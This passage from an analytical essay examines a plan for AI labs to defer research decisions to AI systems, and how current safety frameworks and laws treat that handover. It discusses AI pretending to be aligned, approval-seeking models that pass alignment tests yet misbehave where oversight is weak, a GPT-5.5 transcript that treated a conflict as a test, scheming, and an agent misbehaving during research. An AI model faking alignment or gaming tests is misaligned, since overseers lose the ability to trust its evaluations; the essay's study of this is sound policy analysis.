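He recommends deferring to an AI that is only slightly more capable than the task requires, because more capable systems are harder to align and check. To find out whether an AI qualifies, a lab would first rule out anything that could make the tests badly misleading, such as the AI pretending to be aligned. The lab would then test the AI's behaviour and work on any weaknesses it found, without training the AI merely to pass.

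The tests are the most doubtful part of this plan. People need to defer mainly on work they can't check, so a lab would have to test the AI on work they can check and assume the results carry over. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model seeking its grader's approval may score very well on alignment tests and still behave badly where oversight is missing or flawed. In one of their selected transcripts, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader's and a user's preferences as a test, and sided with the user. Greenblatt mostly assumes that someone has solved scheming separately, though he acknowledges that scheming is a large part of the difficulty.

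Another objection is that the basin may not exist, or that labs may not be able to tell whether they have reached it. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like it exists, but says nobody really knows how aligned and capable AI systems would need to be. He suggests aiming for the judgement of the best human experts, but they disagree strongly about what to do. In *TASTE*, researchers comparing safety proposals agreed only slightly more often than chance before discussing them, so a lab would struggle to define a pass mark.

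There may also be no level of AI ability at which deferring is safe. To judge well with little feedback, an AI might need to learn from a few examples as efficiently as a person does. An AI that could do that might quickly become far better than people wherever it had plenty of data. Greenblatt raises this possibility himself and is unsure how likely it is.

He describes the plan as probably the best option for a lab in a rush, but says that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks". He would much prefer that labs bought more time, but he worries that they will put off preparing for deference because it sounds frightening, while they keep building more powerful systems.

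On the evidence so far, the most defensible arrangement for a lab today is to let AI decide on some tasks and people on others, the partial deference that Greenblatt expects to come first. Letting AI run small experiments with clear scores takes much less trust than letting it choose research problems, because the lab can compare what the AI promised with what it delivered. Even then, the lab needs reliable records of what the AI did.

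### What safety frameworks and laws require

The leading labs' safety frameworks mostly cover what an AI can do and which safeguards it therefore needs. Their thresholds for automated AI research don't depend on who chooses the research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement alongside biological and chemical risks and cybersecurity. As Chan and colleagues summarise it, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement when its effect is like giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what researchers had in 2024.

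Anthropic's threshold in early 2026 was AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Google DeepMind's framework recommended high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. A lab could cross Anthropic's threshold while people made every choice and agents wrote the code, and it might stay below the threshold even with AI making every choice if a chip shortage kept progress at the usual pace.

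OpenAI also judges its own progress on self-improvement. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critical essay, points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators in the company's report on GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was an earlier model, and OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sealed environments for models in research. For models the company uses internally, it describes alignment tests and close monitoring. These measures limit the damage an agent can do, but an agent can still choose a team's experiments from inside a sealed environment.

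California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large AI developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A lab that described this could comply even if no person chose any of its experiments. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers loss of control, to meet this law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Chan and colleagues treated a minimum level of human involvement in AI research as something policymakers might still have to decide.

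OpenAI has asked for more legislation. In June 2026, its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed that US companies evaluate their progress toward recursive self-improvement and publish how they track it. Outside assessors would check the measurements, and companies would share them with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. CAISI would also evaluate the most capable models before release, but it couldn't block their release, and companies wouldn't have to wait if it missed its deadline. In September, OpenAI repeated that it and other companies should have to track their progress publicly.

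Whether this would reveal a handover depends on what companies have to measure. A record of who chose the projects and how often people changed the AI's choices would show far more than the amount of code that agents write. The proposal for reporting incidents mentions only "deployed models", so it might not cover an agent that misbehaved during research, as OpenAI's did in July. The outside assessors would help by looking at models in internal use and how companies monitor them.

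The federal framework would also replace state laws on the same risks, so California's duty to describe internal risks would survive only if Congress wrote something similar. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the proposal's obligations have to be met in sequence and depend on prerequisites it doesn't state. For example, assessors can't check a company's progress on self-improvement until someone has worked out how to measure it. OpenAI concedes that policymakers don't yet have a reliable way to measure it.

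Two later statements come closer to requiring a human decision. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published that November by Altman and Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A documentation rule would give staff a fixed point at which to stop a run, but it is meant to show that the run is safe, and a run could be safe without anyone considering it good research. Agents could also write most of the documentation, so the rule's value would depend on how much time people had to read it.
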